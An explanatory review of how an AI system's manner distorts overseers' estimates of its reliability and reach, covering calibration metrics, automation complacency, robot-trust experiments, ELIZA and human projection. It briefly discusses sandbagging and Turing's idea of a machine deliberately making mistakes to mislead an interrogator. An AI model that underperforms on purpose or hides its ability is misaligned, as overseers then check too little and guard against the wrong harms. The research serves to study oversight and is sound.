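# How an AI's presentation distorts human estimates of what it can do

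## What apparent capability is and why overseers depend on it

People judge what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do partly by the quality of its work and partly by its manner, including its tone, fluency, confident or hesitant wording, jokes, and the look of its mistakes. Its manner can make it seem more or less capable than it is. Either error matters most when the system's supervisors make it, because they decide how much of its work to check and which harms to guard against.

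In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave a school physics question to GPT-3.5, a large language model (a program that generates text after training on a great deal of it). A moving 1.5 kg cart hits a stationary 0.5 kg cart and sticks to it. Immediately afterwards, do the two carts have the same velocity, kinetic energy, mass or linear momentum? The model correctly chose velocity. The researchers then prompted it to explain that choice in different tones, with some versions beginning "I am not sure" and others "I am sure". Another assistant, which was not in the study, might give the same answer with a joke about dodgems. A student who knows no mechanics would probably believe the hesitant, expert-sounding and playful versions to different degrees, even though all three give the same answer.

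Presentation is everything about how a system comes across except whether its work is right. It includes the hesitation, the assurance and the joke, as well as length, fluency and how any mistakes look. Capability is what the system can do when someone prompts it well and it is not holding back. One correct answer about carts reveals very little of that. Apparent capability is what an observer believes the system can do after seeing some of its behaviour. An overseer is anyone who must decide whether to check, trust, restrict or release a system, such as the student deciding whether to copy down "velocity" or a government evaluator deciding whether a new model is safe to release.

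Overseers work from apparent capability because nobody can observe the whole of a system's capability. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, give the example of a business owner who wants a language model to answer client emails. No benchmark (a standard set of test questions) covers that owner's emails, and nobody can build one for every possible job. So the owner asks the model a few things, looks at the replies and extrapolates. Vafa and colleagues write the result as a sum over questions:

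$$\text{performance in use} = \sum_x h(x \mid f)\; t(x, f(x))$$

Here *f* is the model, *t* is 1 if its response to question *x* is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *h* is the share of *x* among the questions that people choose to give that model. An ordinary benchmark replaces *h* with a fixed mix of questions. When people choose the mix, a stronger model can do worse than a weaker one. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user who has tried the weaker model might give it only arithmetic, and it then makes no mistakes. After seeing the stronger model handle multivariable calculus, the same user might give it all three subjects. If the three come up equally often, a third of its answers are wrong. The user has wrongly inferred that a model that can do multivariable calculus can also do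 single-variable calculus. This inference is easy to make for people prone to human projection, the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is hard or easy for an AI.

The sum does not show which features of a reply change the user's belief. A user who knows calculus can judge whether the reply is right, but one who doesn't must rely mostly on how it is worded because, as Steyvers and colleagues point out, users do not normally see the probability that a model assigns to its answer. Experts can consult test scores, but the names of the tests can mislead too. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) argues that human-sounding terms, including test names such as "reading comprehension", lead the public to credit a high-scoring program with the whole of the human skill, and that such terms can also influence how AI experts think. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott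 made a similar complaint, advising programmers to rename a routine called "UNDERSTAND" as "G0034" and then see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood.

### How manner and performance can be related

In the cart example, the wording varies while the answer stays the same, so presentation can change only the observer's belief. Steyvers and colleagues designed their multiple-choice experiments the same way. They first recorded the option to which the model gave the highest probability, then prompted it to explain that option, so the explanation's wording could not affect the model's score.

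In ordinary use the answer isn't fixed beforehand, so presentation can also change performance. In one of the long, hesitant explanations, GPT-3.5 was told to mention being unsure and added a reason for doubt: the carts might have the same speed but different directions, which is impossible for two carts stuck together. A model that reasons towards its answer in that hesitant style could reach a wrong one. A persona, the character that developers or users give a system through training or prompts, could have the same effect. If a hesitant or jovial persona does lower accuracy, an observer who thinks less of the system is not mistaken.

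A system may also do badly on an evaluation for strategic reasons, which researchers call sandbagging. This is a separate problem from presentation, because an observer who ignores tone and grades every answer correctly can still underestimate what the system can do.

These possibilities call for different experiments. Researchers can isolate a change in belief by keeping the content of the answers the same and varying the wording. They can measure a change in performance by scoring the model's answers under each persona. A study that changes the persona, lets the model answer afresh and records only how much people trust it mixes the two effects, so it cannot show whether users were biased by the persona or noticed a real difference in the answers. Neither comparison will detect a system that performs below its full capability under every persona. Detecting that requires elicitation, which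 uses better prompts, extra training or other methods to get a model to show its full capability.

### Two ways oversight goes wrong

An overseer who overestimates a system's reliability checks its work too little. The same overseer can also underestimate the system's reach, meaning the most difficult or dangerous thing it can do, because reliability and reach are different properties. The overseer then does not guard against harm that the system seems unable to cause.

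In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue for separating capability from reliability in AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as modifying code or managing databases. Drawing on safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power, they ask whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, copes with changed conditions, fails predictably and keeps the damage small when it fails. An agent can be highly capable and do poorly on all of these, or be weak and do well within its limits. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that accuracy had improved much more than reliability over 24 months of new releases.

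Their measure of consistency shows why a short look at a system misleads. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share *p* of repeated attempts, the task scores (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Of two agents that each succeed half the time, one that always solves the same half of the tasks scores 1, and one with even odds on every task scores 0. An overseer who watches the erratic agent attempt a hard task once may see it succeed and stop checking, or see it fail and decide that the task is beyond it. Either would be a mistake, because one success proves that the agent can do the task but is weak evidence that it will succeed next time, and one failure is weak evidence that it can't do the task.

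An AI's presentation can raise people's estimate of how often its work is right while lowering their estimate of what it could do at its best. For example, a software team's coding assistant might write tidy summaries and joke about its silly slips. The manager trusts the summaries and stops reading the code changes. Because of the jokes and slips, the manager also assumes the assistant could do little with the password to the live database, and leaves it where the assistant can use it. Telling the manager that the assistant is less capable than it looks would improve the checking but weaken the protection of the database, and saying it is more capable would do the reverse. General advice to trust AI more or less is too coarse here, because the manager needs to make the two estimates separately. The estimate of what the assistant could do is harder to correct from experience, because unchecked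 errors accumulate where someone may eventually find them, while a missing safeguard can go unnoticed until it is needed.

### Calibration and how to measure it

Calibration is how closely someone's confidence in a set of answers matches how often those answers are right. If a user has 80% confidence in each of a hundred answers and 60 of them are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 percentage points.

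The confidence can be the overseer's or the system's. Steyvers and colleagues use "human confidence" for the probability that a person, judging only from the language of a model's answer, assigns to that answer being correct, and "model confidence" for the probability the model itself assigns. Rabanser and colleagues apply the same standard to the confidence that agents state, so an agent that states 80% confidence should succeed 80% of the time. When stated confidence and success rate don't match, users either over-trust the agent or hold back unnecessarily.

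People are rarely equally confident about everything, so researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and average the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

*N* is the number of answers and *M* the number of bins. |*B*ₘ| is the number of answers in bin *m*, conf is the average confidence in that bin, and acc is the share of its answers that are right. Suppose a user gives 80% confidence to 50 answers and 50% confidence to another 50, and 30 answers in each bin (60%) are right. The gaps are 20 points and 10 points, and each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15.

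This user is overconfident about one group and underconfident about the other. The formula takes absolute values, which removes the direction of the errors, so someone who overrates the system throughout could also have an ECE of 0.15. Steyvers and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and also plot each bin separately. The plots for their multiple-choice questions show that people mostly erred towards overconfidence.

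A user can have a low ECE without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone who knows that a system is right 60% of the time, and gives every answer 60% confidence, has an ECE of zero but cannot tell which answers to check. Researchers therefore often also report the area under the curve (AUC), which measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both measures cover only beliefs about answers the system has already given. A perfectly calibrated user may still badly misjudge the system's reach, meaning what it could do on a task that nobody has given it.

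### Beliefs, trust and reliance

Asking people how likely an answer is to be right measures their belief about performance. A trust rating may also reflect how much they like the system or how comfortable they are with technology in general. Reliance is acting on a system's output, so researchers have to record whether people accept the answer, overrule it or use their own answer. Vigilance is how often and how carefully an overseer checks the work or watches for harm, and researchers also have to measure it from behaviour.

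A person's belief about what an AI can do can change a lot without changing their behaviour. In one version of the model that Vafa and colleagues propose, people hand a question to an AI whenever their belief that it will succeed passes some threshold. Suppose a more assured tone raises that belief from 70% to 85%. People with a threshold of 80% will now hand over the question, but those with a threshold of 90%, which they might set because mistakes would be serious, still won't. Trust ratings may not match behaviour either. Someone with a deadline may use an answer from a system they distrust, and the rules may require an auditor to check every line from a system they trust.

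Better beliefs need not lead to better decisions either. Steyvers and colleagues simulated an assistant whose wording tracks its model confidence by keeping only the responses where the wording a participant saw happened to match that confidence. Participants' estimates became better calibrated and more discriminating, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions became no more accurate. Most of them lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. Across these experiments, they chose the model's option 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. A warning that an answer is uncertain is useful to someone who can look the matter up or ask a colleague, but the experiment allowed neither.

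### Turing's deliberate mistakes and ELIZA

The idea that a machine's manner might hide its ability goes back to Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which proposed an imitation game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. One objection was that the machine's "deadly accuracy" at arithmetic would expose it. Turing replied that a machine programmed for the game "would deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator", though a mechanical fault would probably show itself in a poor choice of mistake. In an example earlier in the paper, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after a pause of about 30 seconds, receives the answer 105621. The correct sum is 105721, but Turing does not comment on the error. An interrogator who took the pause and the error at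 face value would greatly underestimate the machine's arithmetic. This was a thought experiment, which Turing did not test with a real machine or interrogators.

The opposite error appeared in practice in the 1960s. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described a conversation program that ran at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The program looked for keywords in what the user typed and rearranged the user's words around them, so "I am" followed by any phrase could become "How long have you been" followed by the same phrase. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose that persona because a therapist is free "to assume the pose of knowing almost nothing of the real world". A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" will suppose that the therapist has a reason for asking. The speaker supplies the background knowledge and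 insight, then attributes them to the program.

*Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967) tells what became the standard story about ELIZA. Weizenbaum's secretary had long watched him work on the program and knew it was a machine. She asked to try it, typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. He took this as evidence of how well the program kept up an illusion of understanding. This is one anecdote from the program's own author, and her behaviour is weak evidence of what she believed, since she may have wanted privacy whatever she thought of the machine. Weizenbaum later drew a stronger conclusion. Times Higher Education's *Deep Thought and delusions of grandeur* quotes him as writing that a very short exposure could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Smithsonian Magazine reports that projecting human qualities onto a machine is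 now called the "Eliza effect". It is a form of anthropomorphism, a term that also covers designing a system to invite such projection.

The illusion depended on users staying in role. They were told to imagine a problem and talk as if to a psychiatrist, and Weizenbaum found it remarkable how quickly the replies deteriorated when somebody stopped playing along. DOCTOR also kept the conversation going by concealing its misunderstandings, a tactic he wanted to abandon. A second version of ELIZA, described in the same paper, could run a script that revealed them instead. Given a ball of radius 10 and asked for its area, the program asked whether to treat the ball as a circle, then as a sphere, and calculated the area only after the user agreed to the sphere. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2026), in *Inventing ELIZA*, argue that the popular picture of a simple pattern-matching therapist leaves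 out a sophisticated platform. If they are right, the DOCTOR persona encouraged users to credit the program with an understanding it lacked, and later led readers to overlook much of what it could do.

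## Experiments on trust and checking with automation and robots

An overseer who cannot see how often a system is wrong has to decide what to check based on a belief about its error rate. Suppose that checking an item takes 3 minutes and always catches an error, and that each missed error wastes 100 minutes later. An overseer who believes that 1% of items are wrong expects to lose 1 minute per item by not checking (0.01 × 100), which is less than the 3 minutes a check takes, and so does not check. If the true error rate is 10%, the overseer loses an average of 10 minutes per item. Over a hundred items, that is about 1,000 minutes, when checking all of them would have taken 300.

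In general, an overseer expects checking to pay when

$$\hat{p}\,L > c$$

where *p̂* is the believed error rate, *L* is the loss from a missed error and *c* is the cost of a check. In this example the break-even rate is 3/100, or 3%. A reassuring tone that lowers the believed rate from 4% to 2% therefore ends the checking. The opposite mistake is cheaper here. An overseer who believes the rate is 10% when it is really 1% wastes 2 minutes per item on needless checks, whereas the overconfident overseer wastes 7.

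The overseer must also estimate *L*, which depends on what the system can access and affect. One bad command from the coding assistant with the database password might cause a loss of 10,000 minutes, which would make checking worthwhile at any error rate above 0.03%.

### Complacency in a flight simulator

Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system that has seemed reliable. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) produced it in the laboratory in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people each spent four 30-minute sessions on a PC flight simulation. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine was meant to detect system malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the researchers recorded how many of those the participants caught. The routine's detection rate stayed either high or low throughout for some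 participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. For some people in the constant group, reliability was always low, so a good record alone does not explain the lapse. Consistency may have been enough to make people stop checking. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was.

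Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on why people rely on machines, report that later experiments got the same result with highly experienced pilots and with infrequent faults. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on using novices or on simulating faults unrealistically often. They also describe a partial remedy. People were much better at catching the automation's failures after it had handed the monitoring back to them for ten minutes.

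People's self-reported attitudes toward automation predicted their vigilance poorly. In another 1993 experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a questionnaire about their tendency to trust automation caught 53.4% of failures when the automation's reliability was constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%.

Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed such experiments and research on automation bias, in which people defer to a system's output despite contrary evidence. They concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. If that is right, busy overseers who are told the true error rate may believe it and still not check the system's output.

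Lee and See also interpret the same behaviour less critically. Operators who seldom look may be weighing the effort of monitoring against the probability of a failure, and a sensible policy will miss some failures. The checking arithmetic supports this, since an overseer facing a true error rate of 1% is right not to check, even though one item in a hundred goes wrong. A missed failure therefore does not prove complacency. Researchers have to show that people looked less than the effort and risk justified, which they cannot do from detection rates alone.

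### Matching trust to what the system can do

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Workload, self-confidence, time pressure and the effort of engaging the automation can make people rely on it more or less than they trust it. People misuse automation when they trust it beyond what it can do. For example, after an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers.

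Besides the overall level of trust, Lee and See consider how finely trust distinguishes between levels of performance (resolution) and whether it is placed in the right function at the right moment (specificity). Specificity can save a lot of time. Suppose an assistant gets 1% of 80 routine items wrong and 30% of 20 unusual ones. Its overall error rate is 6.8%, so an overseer who knows only that figure checks everything, which takes 300 minutes. An overseer who can recognise the unusual items checks only those, which takes 60 minutes, and expects to lose another 80 minutes to errors in the routine ones, for a total of 140 minutes.

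People can base trust on a system's performance (what it has done), its process (how it works) or its purpose (why someone built it). New users have seen little of its performance, so they may base their trust on its stated purpose, in which case that trust depends heavily on a label or an introduction. Tone also matters, but its effect varies between users. Lee and See cite research in which software that used phrases like "You should definitely do this" appealed to dominant users, while "Perhaps you should do this" appealed to submissive ones. A confident manner could therefore appeal to one overseer and put off another.

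Trust changes with experience, but slowly. A fault lowers trust most at first, and the effect then fades roughly exponentially. A time-series model that included this decay accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance on the automation. A small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large constant error. People kept using faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand. When automation started out unreliable and then improved, its early faults continued to lower people's trust in it.

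Trust may collapse quickly once reliability falls below some level. Lee and See found estimates of that level ranging from 60% to 90%. The overseer in the checking example should start checking once reliability falls below 97%, so an overseer who waits until the system feels untrustworthy may start far too late.

Trust and reliance also affect each other. People do not use a system they distrust, so they may never see it improve. They monitor a trusted system less, so their trust can grow while faults go unnoticed. Random spot checks are one way to avoid both problems. If an overseer checks 20 randomly chosen items, which takes 60 minutes, the chance of finding at least one error is about 88% when the true error rate is 10%, and about 18% when it is 1%. Finding no errors in the 20 items therefore makes a 10% rate much less plausible, though it does not prove that the rate is 1%.

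### Following a robot that has just failed

People in the flight simulator had to notice a failure for themselves, while *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested what people do after they have seen one. Each participant first interacted with a guide robot in a non-emergency task. The researchers then staged an emergency with artificial smoke and fire alarms. All 26 participants followed the robot's directions, although half had just seen it guide badly. In an exploratory follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave by the way they had come in.

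Robinette said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* that the team had expected some people to trust the robot as a guide, but not 100 percent of them. Several features of the design could explain the result:

- The smoke and alarms added urgency and left little time to weigh the earlier error.
- A robot that offers directions in an emergency seems to be there for that purpose, and a mistake in an ordinary task may not cancel that impression.
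- People who did not know the building well had little confidence in their own route. Lee and See cite a study of a car navigation aid in which errors reduced trust and reliance less among drivers in an unfamiliar city.
- Participants may have assumed that a university would not lead them into real danger.

The main experiment exposed everyone to the smoke and alarms, so it cannot separate these explanations. It also measured what people did, which is weak evidence of what they believed. An earlier simulation by Robinette's group suggests that behaviour and belief can diverge. Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues (2017), in *To err is robot*, report that people's attitude to the simulation's emergency guide robot worsened significantly after its first error, but that this did not affect their decision to follow it the next time. A trust questionnaire alone would have shown an appropriate loss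 of confidence and missed the continued reliance.

The robot's manner may add to the problem. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) cites findings that politeness, speech and humanlike facial features raise people's trust in robots, while the evidence on how closely trust follows performance is mixed. The 2016 evacuation experiment is evidence that people can disregard a robot's recent failure, but it did not isolate those features, so it is not evidence that a humanlike manner makes people do so. In a 2024 talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Wagner, one of the experimenters, again concluded that people tend to rely on robots when they should not. The team recommended that robots in dangerous situations either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning".

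### Liking a faulty robot

Mirnig and colleagues studied how a robot's errors affect people's impressions of it when little is at stake. Their 45 participants, mostly students, talked with NAO, a small humanlike robot, and then built things from LEGO on its instructions. A researcher behind a bookshelf controlled the robot. It made no errors with 24 of the participants, but made eight scripted errors in about 12 minutes with the other 21. It cut people off, fell silent for 15 seconds, got stuck repeating a word and failed to grasp an object they held out.

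People liked the faulty robot more, rating it 4.30 out of 5 on average against 3.93 for the flawless one (*p* = 0.044). Their ratings of the robots' intelligence did not differ significantly, at 3.33 for the faulty one and 3.23 for the flawless one (*p* = 0.723). In the closing interview, 15 of the 21 mentioned the errors, so most had noticed them. Mirnig and colleagues connect the result to the pratfall effect, a finding from the 1960s that a mistake can make a highly competent person more attractive.

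The evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. The researchers compared three ratings, and the result for liking would not be significant after a standard correction for three comparisons, which requires a *p*-value below about 0.017. The non-significant difference in perceived intelligence also does not prove that errors had no effect. A rough 95% interval, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from 0.3 points lower for the faulty robot to 0.5 points higher, so a study this small could easily have missed a modest loss of perceived intelligence.

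The type of error probably matters more. The robot's stuttering and interrupting had nothing to do with how well it could do a task, which Mirnig and colleagues suggest is why people did not rate it as less intelligent. They contrast their result with a 2016 experiment by Ragni and colleagues, in which people competed against a robot at reasoning and memory tasks. Participants enjoyed the interaction more when the robot made errors in these tasks, but they rated it as less intelligent, less competent and less reliable. Visible failure at a task may therefore lower people's belief in a robot's ability without making the robot less enjoyable to interact with.

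An apology can make a robot seem more competent without any change in its performance. In a 2010 online survey by Lee and colleagues, also described by Mirnig and colleagues, people rated a service robot lower after it made a mistake, but they saw a robot that apologised as more competent. *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* (2026) takes a less favourable view of politeness, as its title indicates, and cites earlier evidence that users trust a robot's reliability less once it has made errors.

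How an error looks can also affect how intentional people think it is. In a 2010 rock–paper–scissors experiment, a robot sometimes cheated by announcing a different hand from the one it had shown, and people took this for a malfunction. When it changed its gesture instead, they thought it was cheating on purpose. An overseer who sees an odd result as a glitch will look for a bug, while one who suspects it was deliberate may ask what else the machine could do.

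None of these ratings measures vigilance. The closest measure of reliance in the NAO experiment was whether people followed an odd instruction to throw three LEGO blocks on the floor. Of the 19 people in the error group with usable video, 17 threw the blocks, two put them down on the floor, and none refused. But the request was harmless and easy to undo, so obeying it required almost no trust.

### Whether humanlike agents keep trust for longer

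If people forgive a humanlike machine more readily, their trust should fall more slowly as its work gets worse. *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) tested this in three experiments. Participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more humanlike agents broke down less easily, which the researchers call trust resilience, and greater uncertainty magnified the difference. When the agents behaved in a humanlike way to repair trust, the differences between them largely disappeared.

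Resilience is useful after a single unlucky error, but it is harmful when the system really is getting worse, because a more forgiving overseer will cross the 3% line later and leave more bad items unchecked until then.

Trust in humanlike agents may also fall more slowly because people are lenient towards them, or because people begin with unrealistic expectations of plain machines and are more disappointed when they fail. Maehigashi, Tsumura and Yamada (2022) found some support for the second explanation in *Experimental Investigation of Trust in Anthropomorphic Agents as Task Partners*. They recruited 258 people online to do mental arithmetic or recognise emotions in photographs of faces, with answers from a supposed AI, human or robot partner. The partner was right on the first 12 problems, wrong on the next 12 and right on the last 12. In the final sample of 156, people trusted the AI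 more than the human while the answers were correct, and their trust in the AI fell more sharply when the errors began.

The robot's ratings fell between the AI's and the human's, and the researchers suggest that a humanlike body might reduce both over-trust and under-trust. This is tentative because the significant differences were between the AI and the human. The researchers also told participants that the AI and the robot were working with them in real time, while the human had answered the same problems earlier, so the three differed in more than humanlikeness. People may also judge an AI more harshly for getting two-digit addition wrong because they find it easy.

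A more direct replication did not find the effect. In *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024) had 60 people guess the meanings of 96 foreign words. For each word, participants guessed alone, saw an agent's recommendation, rated their trust and then made a final choice. The agent was a human, a robot, a smart speaker or a computer, and its reliability fell from 100% to 67.5%, then 50%, then zero. The decline in trust differed between agents, but there was little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient. Every participant met all four agents, which may have drawn attention to the quality of the agents' answers.

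*Interactions with Pseudo Sapiens*, a Lund University thesis that used video-based methods, also found that users may be less likely to base trust on an agent's humanlike looks or behaviour than on how well it performs. INSEAD Knowledge argues that humanlikeness could make failures worse, because people dislike betrayal and a failure feels more like betrayal when the AI seems to act on its own. Trust resilience is best treated as an effect that appears under some conditions, which nobody has yet identified.

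### From fixed error rates to language models

*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* applies Lee and See's account to AI agents working alongside people under time pressure. Some of the older findings should transfer well. A manager who reviews an agent's code between meetings must divide attention between tasks, as the people in the flight simulator did, and has the same excuse to look elsewhere after a run of apparently good work. The feedback between trust and monitoring also does not depend on the type of machine. Logs of real use can show how often people check, but whether that is often enough depends on the effort checking takes and the harm missed errors cause.

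The error rate is harder to apply to language models. Experimenters set it in advance for the simulator's monitoring routine, which did one narrow job. A language model has no single error rate, because its accuracy depends on the question and, as Vafa and colleagues showed, users choose questions according to what they already believe. An overseer therefore needs a separate estimate for each kind of work.

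Such separate estimates were easier to make with older machines. Lee and See report that a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in other, similar controllers that worked independently. Those operators could tell which controller had failed. A chatbot answers questions about tax law, chemistry and spelling in the same voice, with no sign of how its competence varies between them, so users who come to trust it on one subject may also trust it on the others.

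A language model's errors are also harder to see than a robot's. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), a literature review, found that almost all the robot errors in earlier research were technical failures. People can easily tell that a robot has failed when it drops an object or repeats one word, but a wrong answer in good prose can look just like a right one. Even in the robot experiments, people failed to recognise NAO's 15-second silences as errors ten times, mostly because they were still busy with their LEGO. *Should robots display what they hear?* (2025) similarly notes that participants may treat a technical error as entirely appropriate behaviour. Experiments built on obvious breakdowns may therefore overstate how quickly users of a language model learn from its mistakes.

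Checks on such answers are also often slower and less certain. If a check catches only half the errors, the break-even rate in the opening example doubles from 3% to 6%, because each 3-minute check saves only half as much. Checking may then no longer be worthwhile, even though the errors still do damage. In that case, the overseer needs a better check or a limit on what the system may do.

The biggest difference is the possible loss. The simulator's monitoring routine could miss a malfunction but could not edit files, send messages or use a password. An agent that can do those things may cause a kind of loss that its overseer never listed.

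## Experiments on what people conclude from an AI's mistakes

Most people who judge a language model have seen it make only a few mistakes, so their estimate of its ability depends heavily on what they conclude from each one. An adult who cannot count the letters in a short word is unlikely to pass a business school course. But Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, point out that ChatGPT passed a Wharton course in operations management and also miscounted the r's in "strawberry", a widely shared blunder. Anyone who saw only the miscount and judged ChatGPT by human standards would have badly underestimated it.

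### The ability model

Dreyfuss and Raux describe this kind of reasoning with what they call the ability model. The observer assumes that an agent has a single level of ability, θ, and that each task has a single level of difficulty, δ. The chance of success, *p*(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. There is one more condition, which compares a more able agent θ′ with a less able agent θ, on a harder task δ′ and an easier task δ:

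$$\frac{p(\theta',\delta')}{p(\theta,\delta')} \ge \frac{p(\theta',\delta)}{p(\theta,\delta)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1-p(\theta',\delta)}{1-p(\theta,\delta)} \le \frac{1-p(\theta',\delta')}{1-p(\theta,\delta')}$$

The left-hand inequality means that succeeding at a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than succeeding at an easy one, and the right-hand inequality means that failing at an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing at a hard one. Examiners use models of this form to score standardised tests.

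Suppose an agent is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong agent passes easy tasks 95% of the time and hard ones 60% of the time, while a weak agent passes them 70% and 20% of the time. The observer sees the agent fail an easy task. By Bayes' rule, with the even prior odds cancelling out,

$$P(\text{strong} \mid \text{easy failure}) = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.30} \approx 14\%$$

Failing a hard task instead leaves a chance of 0.40/(0.40 + 0.80), or 33%, that the agent is strong.

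Now suppose that a task's difficulty for humans doesn't affect the agent's chance of passing it. A strong agent passes 90% of all tasks and a weak one 50%. If the agent was equally likely to be strong or weak beforehand, a failure on any task leaves a 17% chance that it is strong (0.10/0.60).

| What the observer sees | Chance the agent is strong, if difficulty matters | Chance the agent is strong, if it does not |
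|---|---|---|
| Failure on an easy task | 14% | 17% |
| Failure on a hard task | 33% | 17% |
| Success on an easy task | 58% | 64% |
| Success on a hard task | 75% | 64% |

An observer who uses the middle column for a system that belongs in the right-hand one judges the easy failure only slightly too harshly. Excusing the hard failure is a much larger mistake, and the observer also gives the system too much credit for the hard success. The sizes of these errors would change with other success rates.

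At even odds, an observer who thinks difficulty matters expects the agent to pass a hard task 40% of the time, but only 26% after seeing it fail one easy task. If difficulty were irrelevant, the correct forecast after that failure would be 57%. An overseer judging whether a system could carry out a difficult, harmful task may make the same underestimate after watching it fail a simple one.

Human projection enters the model through the difficulty term. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a person perceives for an AI as a weighted average:

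$$\tilde{\delta}^{A} = \lambda\,\delta^{H} + (1-\lambda)\,\delta^{A}$$

Here δᴴ is the task's difficulty for humans, δᴬ is its difficulty for the AI, and λ is the degree of projection, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The formula follows from assuming that people start from what is hard for humans and adjust when they pick up hints about what is hard for an AI. If the hints are as imprecise as the starting guess, λ is 0.5, and it approaches 1 as the hints become less precise.

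### School mathematics problems

To test the model, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for humans did little to predict an AI's performance. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, ranging from fourth grade to high school, and measured each problem's difficulty as the percentage of adults who got it wrong. They gave the same problems to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. It answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, and failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty.

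In December 2023 the researchers asked 911 people to solve ten of the problems and estimate the chance that ChatGPT had answered each one correctly. Another 222 people made the same estimates for a randomly chosen person. Neither group knew about the other, and the instructions never mentioned difficulty. Participants earned a small bonus for accurate estimates.

People's mean estimate of ChatGPT's success rate was 80%, which was almost exactly right. But they estimated about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, when its real success rate was about the same on both. Their estimate fell by about 3 points for each 10-point increase in a problem's difficulty for humans. An overseer with these beliefs would estimate the overall error rate well but check too few of the answers to easy problems.

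For a randomly chosen person, the same increase in difficulty lowered the estimate by almost 7 points. The smaller drop for ChatGPT might mean that people only partly projected human difficulty onto it, or that they thought machines were good at mathematics in general. The researchers compared the ChatGPT group with the most optimistic tenth of people judging humans, and the drops were nearly the same (3.2 and 3.5 points). The belief that machines are good at mathematics therefore probably explains some of the difference.

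In another part of the experiment, participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving one of the hardest problems, saw whether it had passed or failed a different problem, and then revised their estimate. As the model predicts, success on a hard problem raised the estimate more than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy problem lowered it more than failure on a hard one.

The regression slopes and the average difficulty of the problems shown imply that a success on a hard problem raised participants' predictions about 13 points more than a success on an easy one, while a failure on an easy problem lowered them only about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may also compare tasks directly. Participants always predicted performance on a hard problem, so a failure on an easy one may have seemed less relevant, which would partly offset the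 stronger evidence of low ability.

### Giving an AI all of the work or none

Someone who ranks agents on a single scale of ability will find it hard to divide work between people and an AI. Suppose a firm gives an AI only its hard tasks, and the AI does them better than the staff. The firm concludes that the AI is more able overall and gives it the easy tasks too. If the AI does worse than the staff on those, the firm concludes that it is worse at everything and withdraws it. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, with complete projection, using the AI for only one of two kinds of task is never stable, even when it is the best policy. Using no AI is always stable, because a firm that never tries the AI never sees evidence against its low opinion of it.

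They tested a version of this in August 2024, with problems marked blue or green. People got 78% of the blue problems right and 23% of the green ones, while the AI's success rate was 66% on both. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a human or to the AI, and saw whether each choice succeeded. They then decided who should do a final ten problems of each colour. The expected number of successes out of 20 was 14.4 if the AI did only the green problems, 13.2 if it did all of them, and 10.1 if it did none.

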